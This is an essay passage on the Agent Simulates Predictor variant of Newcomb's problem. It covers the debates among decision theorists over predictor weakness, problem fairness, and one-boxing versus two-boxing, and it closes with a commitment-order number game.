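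Scriven could have stipulated an unlimited chooser. Lewis and Richardson accept that nobody could predict such a chooser, but they point out that the predictor could then be unlimited too. If their premise is false, neither would ever finish calculating, so an unlimited chooser would have to be able to calculate forever. They don't accept that this is possible even in principle.

In ASP, the agent and the predictor both finish their calculations. The predictor doesn't simulate the agent, and the length of its proof grows only with the number of digits in the agent's search limit, so a much longer search adds little to its work. The agent has ample time to repeat the predictor's calculation. The premise that Lewis and Richardson rejected is therefore true of this pair, and Scriven's argument would apply if the agent were contrapredictive.

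But the agent only wants money, so it takes both boxes whether it calculates that the large box is full or empty. This would falsify a prediction that it takes one box and confirm a prediction that it takes both, so the predictor can be reliable by predicting that it takes both. Scriven allowed for this, since his theorem doesn't cover people who would act as predicted even if they knew the prediction. To be contrapredictive in ASP, the agent would have to value proving the predictor wrong at more than the $1,000 it would give up by leaving the small box.

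Kosoy raised the same worry about the first round of repeated play. Demski replied that the agent has no motive to defeat the predictor, and the payoffs support this. Suppose a program simulates the predictor and does the opposite of what it predicts, while the predictor searches for proofs in a sound system and leaves the large box empty if it finds none. The predictor can't prove anything about the program's choice, because the program would do the opposite of whatever was proved, and a sound system can't prove something false. The large box therefore stays empty, and the program takes only that box and gets $0, which is $1,000 less than an agent that takes both would get.

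One reader of Slepnev's post saw a different contradiction. The reader objected that the predictor is assumed to foresee the agent's choice, yet the agent's options are compared as if the prediction would stay the same whatever the agent chose. These assumptions don't conflict, because the first is about what actually happens (A=2 and Ω=2) and the second is about what would happen if the agent acted differently. The reader's complaint is about how to evaluate that hypothetical.

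The predictor in ASP also only has to be right about one particular agent. It can fail on many other programs and still prove, in a few lines, what this one will do. So the older argument that no omniscient predictor can exist, which Takács defends, doesn't rule out ASP.

### How weak can a predictor be?

Kosoy had a second doubt, which she put to Scott Garrabrant as a joke and later described as half-serious. The joke was about a "predictor" for the Prisoner's Dilemma with a single line of code, which always defects, and a comment to the effect that it defects only because it knows you will. The equivalent in ASP is a program that always leaves the large box empty, with a comment to the effect that it foresaw you would take both. This prediction is right for every agent that calculates the program's output and takes the better payoff. Yet nobody would think the agent should take one box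 against it, and Demski agreed that some predictors are too weak for the agent to care about.

The one-line program and Drescher's predictor do the same thing when they face the ASP agent and differ only in how they treat other programs. Drescher's predictor fills the large box for "return 1", while the one-line program leaves it empty. An agent that simulates them gets Ω=2 from both, so it can't tell from the simulation alone whether it is facing a predictor or a constant. It would have to work out what the other program would have done if the agent had been different.

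Even that comparison doesn't settle every case. Suppose a program fills the large box only if the agent's source code is exactly the text "return 1". The program responds to the agent and is always right about "return 1", but an agent that compares payoffs can't get the million from this program, however early the agent decides. Drescher's predictor is better because it can recognise one-boxing in programs with many different designs. How many it recognises depends on its axioms and its search, so there is no sharp line between predicting a choice and merely recognising certain programs.

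### Is the problem fair?

In 2018, Chris Leong asked on LessWrong whether ASP is a fair problem. The question comes from functional decision theory, whose defenders admit that no theory can do well in every situation. Someone could punish every agent that isn't an "alphabetical decision theorist", which picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. Agents with any other theory would do badly whatever they chose. Defenders of functional decision theory regard the ordinary Newcomb's problem as fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent chooses, not on how it reaches that choice.

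Leong accepted this for the ordinary problem but not for ASP, where the predictor may fail if the agent's algorithm is too complex. A few programs show the difference. Assume again that the predictor searches for a proof of limited length and leaves the large box empty by default:

| Agent's program | Choice | Large box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| "return 1" | one box | full | $1,000,000 |
| runs a calculation too complex for the predictor to analyse, which happens to return 1 | one box | empty | $0 |
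| simulates the predictor and does the opposite | one box | empty | $0 |
| simulates the predictor and takes the better payoff | both boxes | empty | $1,000 |

The first three programs make the same choice, but only one gets the million. In the ordinary problem, where the predictor runs the agent to the end, the first two would get the same payoff. The third would never finish, because it and the predictor would keep simulating each other. Leong is therefore right that the payoff in ASP depends on more than the choice.

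Wei Dai disagreed with this conclusion because he considered a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and he thought ASP did this for bargaining. He also saw no point in defining a class of fair problems that leaves ASP out, since ASP didn't look impossible to solve. Leong replied that real life can be unfair too, and that a theory that does well in ASP would probably do badly elsewhere. Dai answered that if one theory does well in problems like ASP and another does well in the rest, one can combine them into a theory that first classifies the problem and then applies whichever of the two suits it.

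The construction doesn't account for the time the first step takes. An agent that spends too long classifying the problem may already be too complex for the predictor to analyse. Demski also doubted that a logical inductor could recognise ASP in its earliest beliefs. The combined theory works only if the predictor can also follow the classification, so Dai's argument makes it plausible, but doesn't guarantee, that some agent handles both kinds of problem.

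Another commenter had defined three classes of problems that are fair for updateless decision theory: single-player games that unfold as a tree of moves, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic, which deals with what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. The three are essentially equivalent, and ASP doesn't fit any of them. The commenter knew of no such class for ordinary programs without an oracle and left the question open.

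Another reply defended ASP by placing it in a long sequence of similar problems. The predictor is a logical inductor, and in each new instance the agent and the predictor both have enough computing power to know what happened in all the earlier ones. The predictor eventually learns whatever policy the agent follows, so in the long run only the policy matters, not the source code. For example, if two agents with entirely different programs have both taken one box in the last 10,000 instances, the predictor will expect both to do it again.

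This defence makes the problem fair by the original standard, but also changes it. The predictor now learns from the agent's past actions, whereas a predictor that only reads source code would not use that record. An agent that cares about later rounds also has an ordinary reason to take one box in such a sequence, as Kosoy's analysis of repeated play shows. The defence therefore doesn't establish what an agent should do if it faces the problem only once.

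Kosoy had never been convinced that the purely logical, one-off version is fair. Logical inductors are one way to specify a weak predictor, but she doubted that a theory of rationality should have to succeed in settings where someone has inserted the logic ad hoc. Demski was willing to drop the purely logical cases as requirements and keep the versions that involve learning. He still thought it notable that one can construct such similar problems for logic and for learning.

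Fairness can't decide between the two choices, because the rival theories define it differently. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses the requirement that a fair problem's outcome depend only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in that problem. If "depend" means that the agent's behaviour is evidence about the outcome, evidential decision theory will often do best. A causal decision theorist can say that even the ordinary Newcomb problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz concludes that functional decision theory does best only if "depend" is interpreted to suit it.

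### The case for taking both boxes

When the agent in ASP makes its choice, it has calculated that the large box is empty, so it can have $1,000 or nothing. The usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem covers two cases, a full large box and an empty one, but this agent knows which case it is in.

The prediction is also beyond the agent's influence in a stronger sense than usual. Amanda Askell has suggested imagining that Newcomb's predictor is your great-grandfather, who died long ago. It is then hard to believe that your choice could affect what he put in the boxes. The output of a fixed program is even more remote than a past event, because it is determined before anyone runs the program.

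The agent in LaVictoire's model can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so it can't assume, as a defender of one-boxing might, that the predictor is reliable and the large box will be full if the agent takes only that box. For this reason, a comment on *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* suggests that taking both boxes may be the right choice there. When the agent considers taking one box, its axioms don't rule out that the predictor's axioms have led to a false conclusion, in which case the large box is empty and the agent gets nothing.

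A sound agent can't both calculate the prediction and prove that it matches its own choice, so a better programmer wouldn't have added the missing axiom. The case would be weaker if the agent could easily acquire this trust in the prediction.

One-boxers reply that they end up richer. Schwarz objects that this depends on how one measures success. If you compare agents who face the same boxes, those who take both always get $1,000 more. One-boxers do better only if you also count the better boxes they tend to face. He illustrates this with a blackmailer who will ruin you unless you pay $1. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. He thinks you should obviously pay, because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. By the same reasoning, the agent in ASP can't choose a full box.

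Schwarz accepts that an engineer who designs an agent should care about which situations it will get into. But which agent is best to build then depends on the environment. If someone offered good options to causal decision theorists and only bad ones to functional decision theorists, the engineer would do well to build a causal decision theorist, but this wouldn't make causal decision theory correct.

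Schwarz adds that the engineer could change what the agent wants instead of how it decides. A man who is too proud to give in to blackmail will rationally refuse to pay, and blackmailers will leave him alone. Schwarz doesn't propose this for Newcomb's problem, which he thinks practically never arises, but it works in ASP. If the agent dislikes taking the small box as much as losing $1,001, and the large box contains X, then taking one box is worth X to the agent and taking both is worth X − $1. Slepnev's argument then gives the opposite result. The predictor proves that the agent will take one box and fills the large box, so the agent gets $1,000,000. The agent still calculates the prediction and takes the action with the higher proven payoff.

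A reader of Schwarz's post objected that if predictions are perfect, the cases where causal decision theory does better are impossible. For example, no one who takes both boxes would find the large one full. Schwarz replied that he meant predictors that are reliable but sometimes wrong. In ASP, one of his comparisons holds even with a predictor that never proves anything false. Some one-boxers face an empty box because the predictor could prove nothing about them, and they get $1,000 less than agents who take both boxes.

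### The case for taking one box

Drescher complained that the agent would do better if it ran another decision theory. The difference is $999,000. The predictor fills the large box for any program that it can prove will take one box, whatever decision theory the program uses. The program might take one box because it always returns 1, because it chose early, or because it assigns the small box negative value. In ASP, the agent loses the million because of what it would do if the large box were full, so the problem is less arbitrary than Schwarz's example, where someone singles out a theory and punishes it.

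The agent can also work this out. PA proves that "return 1" takes one box, and an agent with enough computing time can run the predictor on that program and find that the program gets the million. By then it may be too late to use the result. But if a theory leaves an agent with $1,000 and a proof that a one-line program would have received $1,000,000, that outcome at least needs an explanation.

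Schwarz would explain this by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. In a reply to a reader, he agrees that agents in Newcomb's problem would be better off if they were, and always had been, irrational, but he denies that this makes taking one box the rational choice. So the two sides agree on the payoffs in the table above and disagree about whether to evaluate the act or the program that produces it.

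One reader of Slepnev's post tried to get around this disagreement by moving the choice to an earlier time. If the agent's decision is already settled when it runs the simulation, the important choice came before that, when the agent didn't know the prediction. What the agent should have decided then is the ordinary Newcomb's problem again. This won't persuade someone who takes both boxes in the ordinary problem, since the prediction was just as fixed at the earlier time. But it is a good answer to anyone who takes both boxes in ASP only because the agent knows that the large box is empty. The agent knows this because it chose to calculate the prediction before deciding.

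Kosoy and Demski discussed a similar point. Kosoy thought that an agent that cares too little about the future to take one box now should still accept any way of committing itself to take one box in the next round, provided the predictor can see the commitment. Demski thought that such an agent still had something to regret, because it could imagine the strategy of taking one box and see that this would have earned more. He suspected that a proper definition of this kind of regret, which he didn't have, would make it possible to design a learner that takes one box.

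Both sides can accept that an agent gains nothing by switching to one box at the last moment. If its program would normally take both boxes and it deviates after calculating Ω=2, it gets $0. The million goes to agents that would take one box even after finding it full, and whose code lets the predictor prove this in advance. In that sense, taking both boxes is the ASP agent's best remaining option, but its program is a bad design for a world where such predictors are common. Whether to call the choice itself a mistake depends on whether rationality is a standard for acts or for the procedures that select them, which the payoffs alone don't determine.

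### Claiming nine dollars out of ten

The number game raises the same issue without any formal systems. Two players each write down a claim of 0 to 10 dollars, and they are paid only if the claims add up to at most 10. Wei Dai believes he was the first to come up with it, as an example that UDT seems to handle badly.

Suppose a human plays against a machine that predicts the human's number perfectly. If the human writes m, the machine does best by writing 10 − m, because a smaller number wastes money and a larger one leaves both with nothing. The human, who knows this, can expect to receive whatever number they write:

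- If the human writes 5, the machine writes 5.
- If the human writes 9, the machine writes 1, because $1 is better than nothing.
- If the human writes 10, the machine gets nothing whatever it writes, so it has no reason to write 0 and let the human have the money.

Nine is therefore the highest number that still gives the machine a reason to cooperate. The human gets $9 and the machine $1.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the game to two players who each claim $1 or $2, with a combined limit of $3. Each player gets what they claimed unless both claim $2, in which case they get nothing. Readers pointed out that, despite the title, this is closer to the game of chicken, because a player who knows that the other will claim $2 does better by claiming $1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does.

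The human can profit even if the machine is an imperfect predictor. Suppose it predicts the human's claim correctly with probability p. Claiming $1 always pays $1. Claiming $2 pays $2 if the machine predicts it, and nothing if the machine predicts $1 and claims $2 itself. The average payoff from claiming $2 is therefore 2p dollars, so the human should claim $2 whenever p is above one half. At 60% accuracy, for example, claiming $2 pays $1.20 on average.

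The machine seems to lose money because the human's number is settled first, rather than because the machine predicts too well. One comment notes that the player who writes second also does worse if the other shows their number and leaves the room before the second has written anything. If the human shows a 9 and leaves, any opponent who can read should write 1, even one that can't predict. If the machine goes first and shows a 9, the human should write 1, and the machine gets the $9 despite its predictive power.

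The harm therefore comes from the order of commitment, and predictive power matters because it can determine that order. The human doesn't have to show the number, because the machine will find it out anyway, which has the same effect as a public commitment. Another comment gives the extreme case of a rock on the accelerator in a game of chicken. The rock beats any intelligent driver because it can't swerve. A reply objects that a rock doesn't win anything, since it has no preferences, but the other driver still has to swerve.

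A reader asked why the machine doesn't rewrite itself to always write 9. This works against a human who knows about the change and adapts to it. But the human in the example has only heard that UDT predicts very well, so the human would still write 9, and both would get nothing. Refusing to back down therefore helps only if the other player learns of the refusal before choosing a number.

In ASP, a short calculation settles the predictor's answer, and the agent can repeat it before choosing, so the agent effectively moves second. An agent that decides early, or whose response to a full box is easy to prove, lets the predictor respond to it instead, however much computing power the agent has. The predictor has nothing to gain from moving first. In the number game the human gets most of what the machine gives up, but in ASP nobody gets the million that the agent loses.
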